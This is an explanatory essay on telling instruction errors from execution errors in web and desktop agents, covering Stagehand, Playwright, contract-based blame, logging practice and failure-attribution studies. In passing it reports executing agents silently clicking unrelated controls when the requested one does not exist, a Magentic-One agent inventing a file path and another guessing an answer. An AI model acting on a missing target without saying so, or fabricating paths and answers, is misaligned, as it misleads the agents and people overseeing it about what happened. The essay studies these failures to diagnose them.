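# Telling instruction errors from execution errors when agents use natural-language tools

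## What it means for the instruction or the execution to be at fault

AI agents built on large language models can operate websites and desktop programs. They read the screen, choose an action such as a click, perform it and read the screen again. Many systems split this work between two models. The *outer agent* plans the task and writes instructions in natural language. The *executing agent* receives one instruction at a time, chooses an element on the screen and acts on it. An outer agent might write "click Cancel to discard the edits" without knowing where that button is on the page. This is an *intent-level instruction*, which describes what the outer agent wants in ordinary words and leaves the choice of element to the executing agent. *Grounding* means matching those words to a particular element or point on the screen, and the *intended target* is the element the outer agent meant.

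When an executing agent clicks the wrong element, the instruction may have failed to identify the target, or the agent may have clicked something else even though the instruction identified it. These errors need different fixes, because a better executing agent can't make an instruction that fits two buttons fit only one, and better wording does little for an agent that misreads clear sentences.

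Vendors tend to blame the instruction. AskUI, which makes software-testing agents, says in its troubleshooting page *Misclicks & stuck runs* that vague element descriptions are "the most common cause" of wrong clicks. Nearly all the advice on wrong selections in Stagehand's *What is act()?* is also for whoever writes the instruction, and it recommends adding visual cues, position or context, using unique identifiers, and previewing the choice. Neither page gives figures, and vendors would give this advice whether wording caused most wrong clicks or only a minority, because wording is the part a customer can change.

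### From intention to click

Stagehand is a browser-automation library from the company Browserbase, and its `act()` method is a minimal example of a natural-language tool. A program or another model calls `act("click the add to cart button")`, and Stagehand carries out the instruction in the browser. Stagehand's reference page for the method, *Act*, covers version 4.

Before the call, the outer agent forms an intention about one element, based on whatever picture of the page it has. It then writes a sentence, which is all it passes to Stagehand. Stagehand takes a snapshot of the page as an accessibility tree, the outline of roles and labels that browsers build for screen readers, and merges in the trees of any embedded frames. A language model grounds the sentence in that snapshot by picking an element and a method such as `click`, `fill` or `hover`. Stagehand then performs the action in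 the browser and returns a result.

The result holds a success flag, a message, a description and a list of the actions performed, each with a selector (a machine-readable address for the element). One example result in the documentation lists two clicks, on elements described as "Favorite Colour" and "Peach", with the full path of each element.

Stagehand's version 3 reference defines the success flag as whether the action completed, so a click on the wrong button also counts as a success. The executing agent could hardly report more, because it never received the intention behind the instruction and has nothing to compare the click with. The outer agent has the intention and could compare it with the returned description, if it receives that description. In a published copy of the code with which Browserbase offers Stagehand as a tool to other models, the calling model gets back "Action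 performed:" followed by its own instruction, which doesn't tell it which element was actually clicked. Browserbase may have changed this since.

Grounding and acting can also be separate steps. Stagehand's `observe()` method returns candidate actions without performing any, and a caller can pass one of them to `act()`, which performs it without using a model. Version 4 has no autonomous agent of its own, and Stagehand's *Prompting best practices* leaves the order of steps, the retries and the stopping condition to whoever writes the calling program.

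### Two Cancel buttons

Take a constructed example. A settings page has an address form with a "Cancel" button under it. Further down, in a panel about the user's plan, there is a "Cancel subscription" button. Someone has half-edited the address and the outer agent wants to discard the edits, so the intended target is the button under the form. It might write any of these:

- "click Cancel", which has two possible readings on this page;
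- "click the Cancel button under the address form", which has one;
- "click Cancel in the pop-up", although there is no pop-up. The outer agent has perhaps assumed that the site asks for confirmation, as many sites do.

Let *T* be the set of elements on the current screen that fit the instruction, *t* the intended target and *c* the element that the executing agent clicked. The instruction is sound if *T* = {*t*}, and the choice of element is sound if *c* is a member of *T*. When both are sound, *c* = *t*. A click on a wrong element therefore means that the instruction, the choice or both were unsound, and one can test for each fault separately.

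A *specification error* occurs when the instruction and the context passed with it do not identify the intended target on the current screen. An *execution error* occurs when they do identify the target, but the executing agent acts on something else or acts in the wrong way. In a *joint failure*, both the instruction and the execution are faulty.

| Case | On the settings page | Fault |
|---|---|---|
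| *T* contains only *t*; *c* is another element | "Click the Cancel button under the address form" leads to a click on "Cancel subscription" | Execution error |
| *T* has several members, including *t*; *c* is a wrong one of them | "Click Cancel" leads to a click on "Cancel subscription" | Specification error |
| *T* has members but leaves out *t*; *c* is in *T* | The outer agent misremembers the layout, writes "click the Cancel button in the plan panel" and gets exactly that | Specification error |
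| *T* is empty; the executing agent clicks something anyway | "Click Cancel in the pop-up" leads to a click on "Cancel subscription" | Joint failure |
| *c* equals *t*; the result is wrong | The click lands on the button under the form and the outcome is still bad | Planning error, environment failure, or an execution error in the manner of acting |

Whether the executing agent is at fault depends on its orders. Some readers will find the second row lenient, since a button labelled only "Cancel" is surely the better guess for "click Cancel", and a careful assistant would have hesitated before ending a subscription. But in a copy of Stagehand's built-in prompt from before version 4, the model is told to return only one action, to choose "the most relevant one" if several are relevant, and to return an empty object if no element matches. Under those orders, an executing agent that picks one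 of two Cancel buttons has done its job, perhaps badly, while one that clicks something else when the button is absent has broken a rule. If the agent had been told to ask whenever two elements fit, the second row would be a joint failure too.

A later line in the same prompt weakens even the rule about absent elements, because it reserves the empty object for requests "completely unrelated" to anything the page offers. "Click Cancel in the pop-up" is not completely unrelated to a page with two Cancel buttons, so a model could comply with that line by clicking the closest match. In real runs, models do substitute other controls for absent ones.

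The table does not cover every combination. If "click Cancel" leads to a click on "Save", the failure is joint, because the instruction was ambiguous and the click matched neither reading. If the executing agent declines to click, it is right to do so when *T* is empty, which leaves only the specification error, but it makes an execution error when *T* = {*t*}. "Click Cancel" may well lead to a click on the right button even though *T* has two members, so counting faults only in failed runs will miss every ambiguous instruction that the executing agent happened to guess correctly.

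Existing error schemes do not always have a category for faulty instructions. In *NaturalGAIA*, Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2025) test a system that separates a planner from an executor on Android phones. They attribute each failed small task to a knowledge deficit (the agent did not know the procedure), a perceptual error (it failed to extract the right information from the screen) or an operational error (it saw correctly but acted imprecisely). These are useful subdivisions of execution error, and the operational kind covers part of the table's last row, such as a single click where the element needed a double click. None of the three is specific to a step whose description did not pick out its target, so that failure would have to be counted as one of the executor's errors.

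### Right element, wrong result

Suppose the user had asked the agent to update the address. The outer agent, confused about where it is in the task, decides to discard the edits. It writes a clear instruction, which is carried out with the correct click. This is a *planning error* because the step itself was wrong for the task. The outer agent is at fault both in planning errors, where it chooses the wrong *t*, and in specification errors, where it words the instruction for *t* badly. A log entry of "outer agent at fault" doesn't distinguish between them, although better wording fixes only specification errors.

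*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example. The task was to find museums and hotels in Anchorage and rank the hotels by total distance to all the selected museums. The baseline browser agent entered the museums as stops on a single route and used the route's length as the total. The answer looked plausible and no click had failed, but the agent had computed the wrong quantity.

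An *environment failure* occurs when the page, application or network prevents or changes the result of a correct action. For example, the server may reject the request, the session may have expired, or a button may do nothing because its script has not loaded. Most of these failures are easy to tell from a wrong click because the record shows that the right element was clicked.

Errors are harder to classify when the screen changes mid-step, because the type of error depends on whether the change comes before or after the executing agent reads the page. Suppose an advertisement loads above the address form after the executing agent reads the page but before it clicks. Everything moves down, and a click aimed at fixed coordinates lands on the wrong button. *T* was {*t*} when the executing agent read the page, and it chose *t*, so this is an environment failure. Now suppose the outer agent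 saw a pop-up and wrote "Click Cancel in the pop-up", but the pop-up closed by itself before the executing agent read the page. The instruction was good when the outer agent wrote it, but *T* is empty on the screen the executing agent reads, so the definition makes this a specification error. The cause is still environmental, and a useful record includes both facts.

Tools differ in how much time they leave between reading a page and acting on it. According to the documentation page *Locators*, Playwright, Microsoft's browser-automation library, finds the element again before every action, so if the page has redrawn itself, the click goes to the new element. Stagehand takes a fresh snapshot for a natural-language instruction, but when it replays a saved action, it skips both the snapshot and the wait for the page to settle. If the saved selector no longer finds anything and the self-healing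 option is on, Stagehand infers the action again and retries once. This does not help when the selector finds a different element, as a path ending in "the 25th box in this section" will once the site adds a box above it. Calling the result an environment failure seems generous to a developer who replayed an hour-old action without checking the page. A reasonable test for fault is whether either party could have read the page again and chose not to.

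Most runs have many steps, so the order of errors matters when assigning fault. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of screens, messages, reasoning and actions in one run. *Failure attribution* means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The *decisive error* is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. On the settings page, a click on "Cancel subscription" might bring up a box with a "Confirm" button. The outer agent, still working on the address, writes "click Confirm" and the executing agent clicks it. Correcting either step would have saved the subscription, so the decisive error is the first click, even though the second click completed the cancellation.

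### What selectors catch

With older automation tools, a developer writes a selector instead of a sentence. A selector is a formal description, such as "a button whose name contains Cancel", and the tool finds the elements that match it. *T* doesn't depend on judgement here, because the matching rule is fixed and anyone can count the matches.

Playwright throws an exception when an operation that implies a single target matches several elements. On the settings page, a search for a button named "Cancel" would find both, because names match on part of the label (the documentation's example finds a "New email" button by the name "New"). The run would stop with the message "strict mode violation", followed by the search and the number of elements it matched, as reproduced by Checkly, a monitoring company. The developer then asks for an exact match, or for the button inside the form, so that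 only one element matches.

Unlike natural language, selectors allow a mechanical rule to detect ambiguity, but only if the rule is switched on. Playwright lets developers bypass the check by asking for the first, last or *n*th match, although its maintainers advise against this because Playwright may click an unintended element if the page changes. According to CodeceptJS's *Element Selection*, that testing framework silently clicks the first of many matches by default and raises an error only when `strict: true` is set. No setting helps when a selector matches exactly one element and it is the wrong one, as in the third row of the table.

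An outer agent that gives instructions in natural language has no such rule to switch on. Under the older Stagehand prompt, the model resolves ambiguity by relevance, and the success flag is the same as for an unambiguous instruction. A cautious caller could recover some of the strictness by calling `observe()` first and counting the candidates. The documentation's sample code for previewing a click on a login button takes the first candidate without counting them and checks only that the method is a click. The count would also be less reliable than Playwright's because it is a model's estimate of *T*. If the model overlooks "Cancel subscription" when it lists candidates, a count of one would wrongly suggest that the instruction is unambiguous.

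### Whose fault is a broken contract?

Programmers have long had a way to decide whether a caller or the routine it calls is at fault. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compares calling a software routine to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Similarly, a routine has a *precondition*, which the caller must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which the routine must satisfy when it returns. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Meyer makes only one party responsible for each condition. If the caller breaks the precondition, the routine has no obligations, just as the courier need not do anything with a 40-kilogram parcel.

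*Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) states the same rule for simple functions, where checking the argument at entry and the result at exit is enough to assign blame. In its example, a function *f* accepts integers greater than 9 and must return a result between 0 and 99. The caller is at fault if the argument is 5, and *f* is at fault if the result is 120.

For a natural-language call, the precondition would be that exactly one element fits the instruction and that it is the intended element, *t*. The postcondition would be that the executing agent acted on a member of *T* in the right way. At entry, the executing agent can check that only one element fits, but not that this element is *t*, because *t* exists only in the outer agent's plan.

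Instructions in ordinary language leave out even the conditions that an executing agent could check. "Click Cancel" doesn't say that there must be only one Cancel button, just as people say "close the door" in a room with two doors and rely on the listener to see which one is open. Under Meyer's rule, a routine without a precondition has the precondition `True`, which any state of the program satisfies, and the same goes for a missing postcondition. Taken literally, this means neither party to an `act()` call can be in breach, since any sentence is admissible and any click fulfils it. Lecture slides from York University treat a similar gap as the fault of both sides. In their example, a banking program opens an account with a balance of −10, and the account code never stated that balances must be positive. The slides blame both because no contract was defined. Neither verdict is much help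 to someone who has to decide what to fix.

The contract analogy may also not fit natural-language instructions. Eiffel Software, which maintains the language Meyer designed around contracts, says in a tutorial that contracts apply only between two software modules, not between software and a human or an external device. For erroneous user input, it prescribes ordinary conditional checks. A sentence from a language model looks more like user input than like a typed argument. If so, the executing agent should treat an ambiguous instruction as a normal event and have a branch to handle it.

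In practice, the executing agent's prompt serves partly as a contract, so the table departs from Meyer in one place, the fourth row. Pure contract theory would blame only the outer agent for that failure, since its request broke the precondition. The table classifies it as a joint failure because the executing agent had an explicit order for that situation and ignored it.

Findler and Felleisen mainly study a harder case, in which one function receives another function as its argument. Suppose *g* may apply the function it receives only to integers above 9, and that function must return a number between 0 and 99. The checker can't test these conditions when *g* is called, so it has to wait until *g* applies the function. If *g* then applies it to 0, *g* is to blame. If *g* applies it to 10 and gets back −10, *g*'s caller is to blame for supplying a faulty function.

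Standing rules for an executing agent work in much the same way. Stagehand lets developers add their own text to the prompt, and gives the example "If a modal is blocking the page, close it before proceeding." (A modal is a box that must be dealt with before the rest of the page responds.) The agent later applies this rule to pages the developer never saw. If it closes a box that was blocking nothing, the execution is at fault because the rule didn't apply. The developer is at fault for writing a bad rule if the box was blocking the page and closing it discarded the user's work. Findler and Felleisen's checker must record both where a contract originated and where the violation came to light. A log of agent runs likewise needs to record where the rule came from and where the failure appeared.

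Blame in this sense guides debugging, but it does not necessarily point to the bug's location. In *Does Blame Shifting Work?*, Lazarek, King and colleagues (2020) asked whether blame is systematically related to the location of bugs in programs, and answered that it "mostly" is.

### Giving the web preconditions

The last step could also use function calls instead of sentences. Jiang and colleagues propose that websites expose *web verbs*, which are functions with typed inputs, structured outputs and documented behaviour, and which may have preconditions and postconditions. A verb can wrap a server interface or a maintained script that clicks through the page. Each verb would have a full name under the site's control, such as `amazon.com::addToCart`. A new attribute in the page's code would mark elements whose address the site's operator promises to keep stable.

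On the settings page, this might give two verbs, `discardAddressEdits` and `cancelSubscription`. The first could require that the form have unsaved edits and guarantee that it shows the stored address afterwards. The tool no longer has to work out what a sentence refers to on the page. If the outer agent calls the wrong verb, the mistake is the agent's and is visible in the call. If `discardAddressEdits` returns with the edits still in place, it has a bug, which its maintainer is responsible for fixing.

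The argument for this is stronger than the measurements supporting it. Jiang and colleagues wrote verbs for more than ten websites and report that over one hundred complex tasks all completed successfully, but they compared their approach with an ordinary browser agent on just two tasks, which they selected. They also cite a leading browser agent, IBM's CUGA, which succeeds on 61.7% of tasks in the WebArena benchmark and on only 35.4% of those that span several sites. These figures show that browsing by clicks is brittle, but they don't separate failures caused by wording from those caused by grounding or planning.

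Their sample code shows how faults can survive the change. The verb `get_direction` takes a start and a destination and returns a travel time, a distance and a route from Google Maps. It finds the two input boxes by their position on the page, a practice that Playwright's maintainers discourage. If it finds no directions, it returns the text "N/A" in all three fields, which satisfies the declared types. A postcondition requiring the distance to be a number would catch this, but someone has to write it.

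Coverage is the larger limit. Jiang and colleagues concede that verbs will not cover the whole web at first, and an agent falls back on clicks when a page has none. They expect sites to add verbs as agents become a common way of reaching services, much as sites once improved their pages for human visitors. Until then, most pages will have a Cancel button but no verb like `discardAddressEdits`, so somebody will still have to specify what "click Cancel" refers to.

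### Fits the instruction, according to whom?

The definitions above depend heavily on *T*, which depends on the reader as well as the words. On the settings page, "Cancel" matches one element if read as an exact label and two if read as a description of what the button does. One objection is that if the boundary between specification and execution errors moves with the reader, the table only disguises a prior decision about whom to blame.

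The objection is right about the dependence. One factor is what the reader can see. Stagehand recommends instructions like "click the red 'Delete' button in the top right", yet the older prompt gives the model an accessibility tree, which usually records roles and labels but not colour. The word "red" may therefore be enough for a person looking at the screen to identify the button, but may not help a model reading the tree.

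Whether an instruction is at fault also depends on what its reader knows. AskUI says its agent has no built-in knowledge of an application's interface and asks developers to write that knowledge into a file, for instance that a grey overlay with a spinner means the page is still loading. In the system of Zheng and colleagues, the planner rewrites each step's description using the result of the previous step, so that a reference to something found earlier includes its name. Without the name, the description would match nothing, or several things.

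Judging whether an instruction was at fault requires choosing a reference reader *R* and recording the context *k* in advance, where *k* is everything sent in the call with the instruction. *T* is then the set of elements on that screen that fit the instruction for *R*, given *k*. Suppose a page has two Cancel buttons. Stagehand accepts a `locator` option that confines the search to one part of the page, so "click Cancel" has exactly one reading if the locator is set to the address form. "Click Cancel to discard the edits" also has exactly one reading for any reader who knows what the two buttons do. A judge who sees only "click Cancel" in a log would wrongly blame the outer agent in the locator case.

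The reader *R* has to be a third party who receives the instruction and the context but not the plan, such as a group of people or a different model. If *R* were the executing agent under examination, whatever it clicked would fit the instruction as it understood it, so *c* would always belong to *T* and a wrong choice of element could never count as an execution error. If *R* were the outer agent, it would know what it meant, so *T* would always be {*t*} and no error could count as a specification error.

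It is usually fairest to give that third party the same view of the page as the executing agent had, because the executing agent cannot use a colour it never received. The label then depends on what the instruction conveyed to a reader with that view, so an outer agent may commit a specification error without having been careless, if nobody told it that colours do not get through.

Some arbitrariness remains. Suppose the reference reader is a group of ten people, nine of whom take "click Cancel" to mean the button under the form and one of whom takes it to mean "Cancel subscription". If one vote is enough for a reading to count, *T* has two members and a click on "Cancel subscription" is a specification error, but if two votes are needed, *T* = {*t*} and the same click is an execution error. The choice between experienced users of the site and newcomers as readers is just as arbitrary, and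 so is the choice of whether two links to the same place count as different elements.

The choice of reader and threshold matters more for some instructions than for others. Almost any sighted reader finds one matching element for "click the Cancel button under the address form" and none for "click Cancel in the pop-up", so the fault in those cases hardly depends on which reader is chosen. For "click Cancel" alone, the verdict depends on both the reader and the threshold, so attributing fault means little without specifying them.

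## Reading the record of a single failure

Suppose the outer agent meant to discard the address edits, and the log shows a click on "Cancel subscription". To find the fault, a reader has to work out from the log which element the outer agent meant (*t*), which elements fitted its words (*T*) and which element the executing agent clicked (*c*). Many logs leave out the page, the context or both, which makes this impossible.

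### What to log

The record of each delegated step should hold the following.

| Item | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The outer agent's reasoning just before the call | Which element it meant |
| The exact instruction | What the words pick out |
| The context passed with it, such as standing rules, earlier messages or a locator | Which readings the context rules out |
| The screen before the action, in the form the executing agent received | Which elements were there to match |
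| The executing agent's stated target | Whether it chose the wrong element or missed the right one |
| The action sent, with its coordinates or selector | What it hit |
| The result returned and the screen after the action | What changed, and what the outer agent could have known about it |

The log has to include the instruction verbatim, because a summary such as "asked to cancel" leaves out the detail that *T* depends on. If the executing agent read an accessibility tree, the log has to include that tree, not just a screenshot. A screenshot is still worth saving, along with the times when the agent read the tree and clicked, because it can show that the page moved in between.

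Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much items missing from a record reduce the accuracy of diagnosis. Their collection, TraceElephant, holds 220 failed runs from three agent systems, recorded by copying every request and response between the agents and the language model. They had language models name the agent and the step responsible for each failure. With complete logs, a diagnosing agent that could search the trace named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs to each step, the figures fell to 56% and 19%, and they fell to 54% and 17% when the description of the system was also removed.

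A log that keeps only outputs still includes the instruction, because the instruction is an output of the agent that wrote it. But the log omits the executing agent's other inputs, including its standing rules and the page it read, so a reader can't determine *T*. Chen and colleagues examined Who&When, an earlier collection of 184 failures with output-only logs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures.

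### Five questions

A reader should decide what the instruction referred to before looking at what the agent clicked. Anyone who already knows that the agent clicked "Cancel subscription" will find it easier to see "click Cancel" as ambiguous.

1. *What did the outer agent mean?* Its reasoning before the call usually names or implies one element, *t*. If that element isn't on the page, note this, because no wording could have picked it out.
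2. *What did the words pick out?* Give the instruction, its context and the earlier screen to the reference reader, who sees neither the plan nor the click, and write down *T*.
3. *What did the executing agent say it was aiming at?* Call this element *s*.
4. *What did it hit?* Find the recorded coordinates or selector on the page as it stood at the moment of the click. This gives *c*.
5. *What changed?* Compare the screens before and after, and compare both with the result that the outer agent received.

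In a constructed log for the settings page, the outer agent's reasoning mentions unsaved edits in the address form, but its instruction is "click Cancel", with no other context. The accessibility tree lists the button under the form and "Cancel subscription". The executing agent writes that it will click "Cancel subscription" and does so. The tool returns a success flag, and the next screen shows a box with a "Confirm" button. So *t* is the button under the form, *T* contains both buttons, and *s* and *c* are each "Cancel subscription". This is a specification error, assuming the executing agent had not been told to ask when two elements fit the instruction. The last screen also shows that the subscription still exists, so the outer agent can back out.

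If the instruction had been "click the Cancel button under the address form", so that *T* = {*t*}, the same click would be an execution error, and *s* would help identify which kind. If the agent wrote that it was going to click "Cancel subscription", it misread the sentence or the page. If it named the button under the form, it apparently chose correctly and missed. Before accepting that explanation, the investigator should compare the page the agent read with the page it clicked, because an advertisement that loaded in between would make this an environment failure.

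If the instruction is "click Cancel in the pop-up" and there is no pop-up, *T* is empty and any click is a joint failure. The stated target still helps in choosing a repair. An agent that writes "there is no pop-up, so I will use the nearest Cancel button" has noticed that the pop-up is missing and needs a stricter rule about reporting it. If the agent writes only "clicking Cancel in the pop-up", it may not have noticed.

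When *c* = *t*, the fifth question is the most informative. If the edits are still in the form after a correct click, the problem is probably the page or the manner of clicking. If the edits are gone and the user wanted them saved, the outer agent made a planning error.

### How far to trust the stated target

The stated target is the weakest evidence in the record. A model generated that text, and nothing forces the coordinates in the same output to agree with it, so it may not match what drove the click. In systems that pair a planner with a separate grounding model, one model may write the description while the other picks the point. An explanation written after the click is even weaker evidence, because the model already has the outcome as input and can generate a reason that fits it. Some statements only repeat the instruction and add no information.

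He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWeave*, train agents to operate phones and use a language model to annotate the failures. They instruct the annotator to treat the agent's text as "a claim, not evidence" and to trust the screenshot when the two conflict. This works for disputes about what was on the screen, but less well for disputes about what the agent was trying to do, which no screenshot shows.

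The position of the click can help a little. A click a few pixels outside the right button suggests that the model found the button but missed it. A click in the middle of "Cancel subscription" suggests that the model chose that button, whatever it wrote. Agents that act through selectors don't provide this evidence, because a selector can't narrowly miss an element the way a click can.

The outer agent's reasoning, *t*, is also generated text, so the same doubt applies to it. The plan and the following step can partly check it. If the outer agent intended the button under the form, its next step should flag the appearance of a subscription box as a mistake, provided that it receives the new screen.

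### One click, different labels

Studies of agents that use graphical interfaces sort failures into categories. Several have a category called "grounding", but they differ on which failures it includes.

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, sort failures into four categories and allow a failure to belong to more than one. They count a grounding error only when the agent's reasoning names the correct target and the click misses it. If the reasoning names a different target, the failure is a cognitive failure (the agent misunderstood the task or the step) or a visual state misunderstanding (it misread the screen). The fourth category covers operations hidden behind a menu or shortcut. This rule usefully separates misplaced clicks from wrong choices of target, but it depends entirely on the agent's stated reasoning. If an agent repeats its instruction and then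 clicks something else, the failure counts as a grounding error even if the agent never located the right element.

He and colleagues assign one category to each failed run. Their visual grounding category is wider than Choi and colleagues' and includes both acting on the wrong element and misreading content visible on the screen. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, an agent misread a spreadsheet cell and put a formula in the "Total Hours" column instead of "Total Earned". Choi and colleagues don't count this as a grounding error, but it would fit He and colleagues' definition.

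*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses six labels, one of which is for mixed planning and grounding failures. Annotators use it when both kinds of error materially affected the run and neither explains the failure alone. This is the closest that any of the three schemes comes to a label for joint failures, but its planning errors are errors in the agent's strategy for the task, such as a wrong sub-goal or a missing step. Two of the 13 systems tested pair a planner with a separate grounding model, so one model hands a step to another, but even for these systems there is no separate label for a badly worded hand-off.

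Suppose the instruction was "click the Cancel button under the address form", and the agent wrote "Cancel subscription" and clicked that button. This is a grounding error under Tran and colleagues' definition and probably under He and colleagues', but it can't be one under Choi and colleagues'. Readers therefore can't infer much about the share of "grounding errors" in one paper from the share in another.

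Reliability varies just as much. He et al. checked their annotator, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra, against two of the authors on 50 failed runs. It agreed with one on 94% of runs and with the other on 96%, while the two authors agreed with each other on 90%. Tran et al. had two models label the same 4,525 failures, and the models agreed on only 25.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed most failures to planning, while a smaller Qwen model favoured grounding and execution. Gemini matched human labels on 45.1% of 559 runs, and on 75.3% when it only had to separate planning and grounding failures from everything else.

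Several things could explain the gap between the two studies. The study by He and colleagues used a newer model and gave it explicit tie-breaking rules. For example, a failure counts as grounding if the action misses a visible target, and as navigation if the target is on another screen. The same researchers wrote these rules and served as the human judges. Tran and colleagues had one person label each run, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed, and their Qwen model saw at most six screenshots per run. Written tie-breaking rules look worth copying whatever explains the gap, since they take almost no effort.

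### Which step to blame

A run may contain many errors. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports 295 errors in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One. In this Microsoft system, an Orchestrator plans and sends instructions to agents such as WebSurfer (for web pages) and FileSurfer (for files). To blame a failure on one step, annotators need a rule for choosing that step.

The definition of a decisive error comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When. In the formal version, one action is corrected and the later ones are then adjusted "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, because every later action is made correct too.

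Under the annotators' guideline, reprinted in *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), annotators first choose one agent, taking the one with the most serious mistake if several erred, and then mark that agent's first mistake. They may therefore mark a serious late error rather than a lesser one that another agent made earlier.

Barke and colleagues look for the first unrecoverable failure. In one Who&When log, they found that the Orchestrator had recovered from the labelled error by switching from WebSurfer to FileSurfer, so they blamed a later step that contained an invented file path. Chen and colleagues also consider each agent's role. If an agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts, they blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed.

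These rules give different answers for the earlier example, in which a wrong click on "Cancel subscription" was followed by "click Confirm". The first click was the decisive error. It is also the step that He and colleagues would label, because they label the earliest error that the agent never corrects. Chen and colleagues would blame the outer agent for "click Confirm" if checking the screen was its job.

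When deciding what to fix, it is better to diagnose both the wrong click and the missed check. The click was still an error, and the executing agent will make it again.

### No label for a poor instruction

Barke and colleagues described the failures in their logs first and grouped them into categories afterwards, so their categories are a fair place to look for faulty instructions between agents. The nine categories are failure to follow instructions or the plan, invention of new information, invalid tool calls, misinterpretation of tool output, misreading the user's intent, under-specified user intent, requests that no tool supports, blocks by safety policies or access restrictions, and system failures.

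None of the categories is specifically for poor instructions from one agent to another. "Click Cancel in the pop-up" could count as invented information, since nothing on the page supports it. "Click Cancel" is harder to place. The nearest category is under-specified user intent, which covers runs where the agent lacked complete information, but its name refers to the user. The category for invalid calls doesn't help either, because a sentence can't be malformed the way a tool call with a missing argument can.

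Under-specified intent was the critical failure in a third of failed runs on τ-bench, a set of retail tasks with a simulated user, but in none of the 44 Magentic-One runs. Perhaps the Orchestrator's wording was never the critical fault, or perhaps annotators had nowhere to record it. The published percentages are consistent with both explanations.

Three annotators applied the categories consistently, with an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement doesn't show that the categories are complete, because annotators can agree on the nearest available label even when none fits well. Each critical step gets exactly one category, so the label for a joint failure records only one of its two parts. Barke and colleagues also list every failure in the run, so the other part may appear there.

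Who&When's annotators name an agent and a step and give the reason in ordinary prose, without fixed categories. They can therefore mention wording, but such cases are hard to count. Ma and colleagues point to a taxonomy called MAST that has a category for misalignment between agents. This category places the problem in the hand-off but doesn't identify which side to repair.

For every delegated step, a developer could record in separate fields whether the instruction was sound and whether the execution was sound, so that joint failures need no label of their own.

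### How often a log gives the right answer

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and tested whether language models could find the agent and the step at fault. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On the hand-built system, Magentic-One, the best step accuracy was 8.77%.

Some of this was due to how the models received the logs. Ma and colleagues repeated the test in which a model gets the whole log at once, and found that GPT-4o often named a step number beyond the end of the log. Numbering the steps raised its accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 6% to 21%, and adding a reminder of the annotators' guideline raised it to 24%. On the shorter logs, from automatically generated teams of agents, numbering alone raised accuracy from 15% to 40%.

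Later methods do better but still miss the labelled step in most long logs. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of which steps depend on which, then estimate how correcting each candidate would change the outcome. Averaged over six models, this found the labelled step in 44.79% of the automatically generated runs and 20.69% of the hand-built ones, compared with 32.28% and 16.67% for the strongest earlier method tested. Length probably explains much of the difference between the two groups, since their logs average 8.7 and 51.6 steps. Chen and colleagues' 30.3% comes from different runs with fuller logs, so it isn't directly comparable.

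Automated tools for reading these records also tend to pick out conspicuous errors. In one Magentic-One run, the Orchestrator planned as if a PDF had downloaded when it had not. Barke and colleagues' diagnostic tool checks each step against automatically written rules and passes the violations to a model. It attributed the failure instead to a safety filter that stopped the run at step 51. A wrong click early in a run is easy to overlook for the same reason, especially if the tool that made the click reported success.

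All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and some of those labels are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain before settling them by discussion. Ma and colleagues re-read 29 of the Magentic-One runs on questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the system had tried several plans, each with its own possible decisive error. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. In five, they could not separate one agent's fault from another's. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

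GPT-5 identified the labeled step in 53% of the 15 runs with firm labels, but in only 7% of the runs with uncertain labels. GPT-4o did so in 44% and 24%, respectively. The samples are small, and Ma and colleagues were arguing for a different method, but such wide gaps suggest that some of the measured error comes from the labels.

### The control that did not exist

One of the five coordination cases is a real version of "click Cancel in the pop-up". Magentic-One was looking for a particular web page connected with 2015, and it first planned to scroll. Who&When puts its label at step 32, when WebSurfer did not go straight to the bottom of the page as instructed. The Orchestrator then planned to use the site's calendar instead.

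At steps 53 to 55, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click the target year, 2015, in the calendar. The calendar had no control for choosing a year, but WebSurfer did not report this and clicked an unrelated control. The run stayed stuck in the calendar until the Orchestrator changed plan again. The Orchestrator went back to something like the first approach, then tried to guess the page's address from the pattern of other addresses. The run ended at step 92, when a content filter caused an error in the call to the language model.

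Ma and colleagues conclude that both agents failed and that blaming either one alone would be inappropriate. In a shorter note on the same steps, they write only that WebSurfer could not click the year because the calendar had no year filter, which sounds more like a limitation of the page. The same three steps can look like a bad instruction, a bad click or an awkward website, depending on how the annotator words the note.

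Applying the five questions gives a firmer answer. The Orchestrator's intended target was a control for the year 2015, which did not exist, so *T* was empty. WebSurfer clicked something anyway and changed nothing useful. By the definitions used here, this is a joint failure if WebSurfer was supposed to report missing controls. Rewording the instruction would not have helped, because there was no element to describe. The Orchestrator needed the information that the calendar had no year control, and WebSurfer was best placed to report this.

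Most of the other coordination cases also arose because something was missing. In three of them, the Orchestrator asked FileSurfer to open a PDF that WebSurfer may not have downloaded. In one run, FileSurfer tried an invented file path, which resembles the click on the unrelated control. In the other two, it got "File not found", which is the correct response when a file is absent, so the fault could lie with either the Orchestrator or WebSurfer. In the fifth case, the Orchestrator failed to check text extracted from an image, and WebSurfer guessed the answer.

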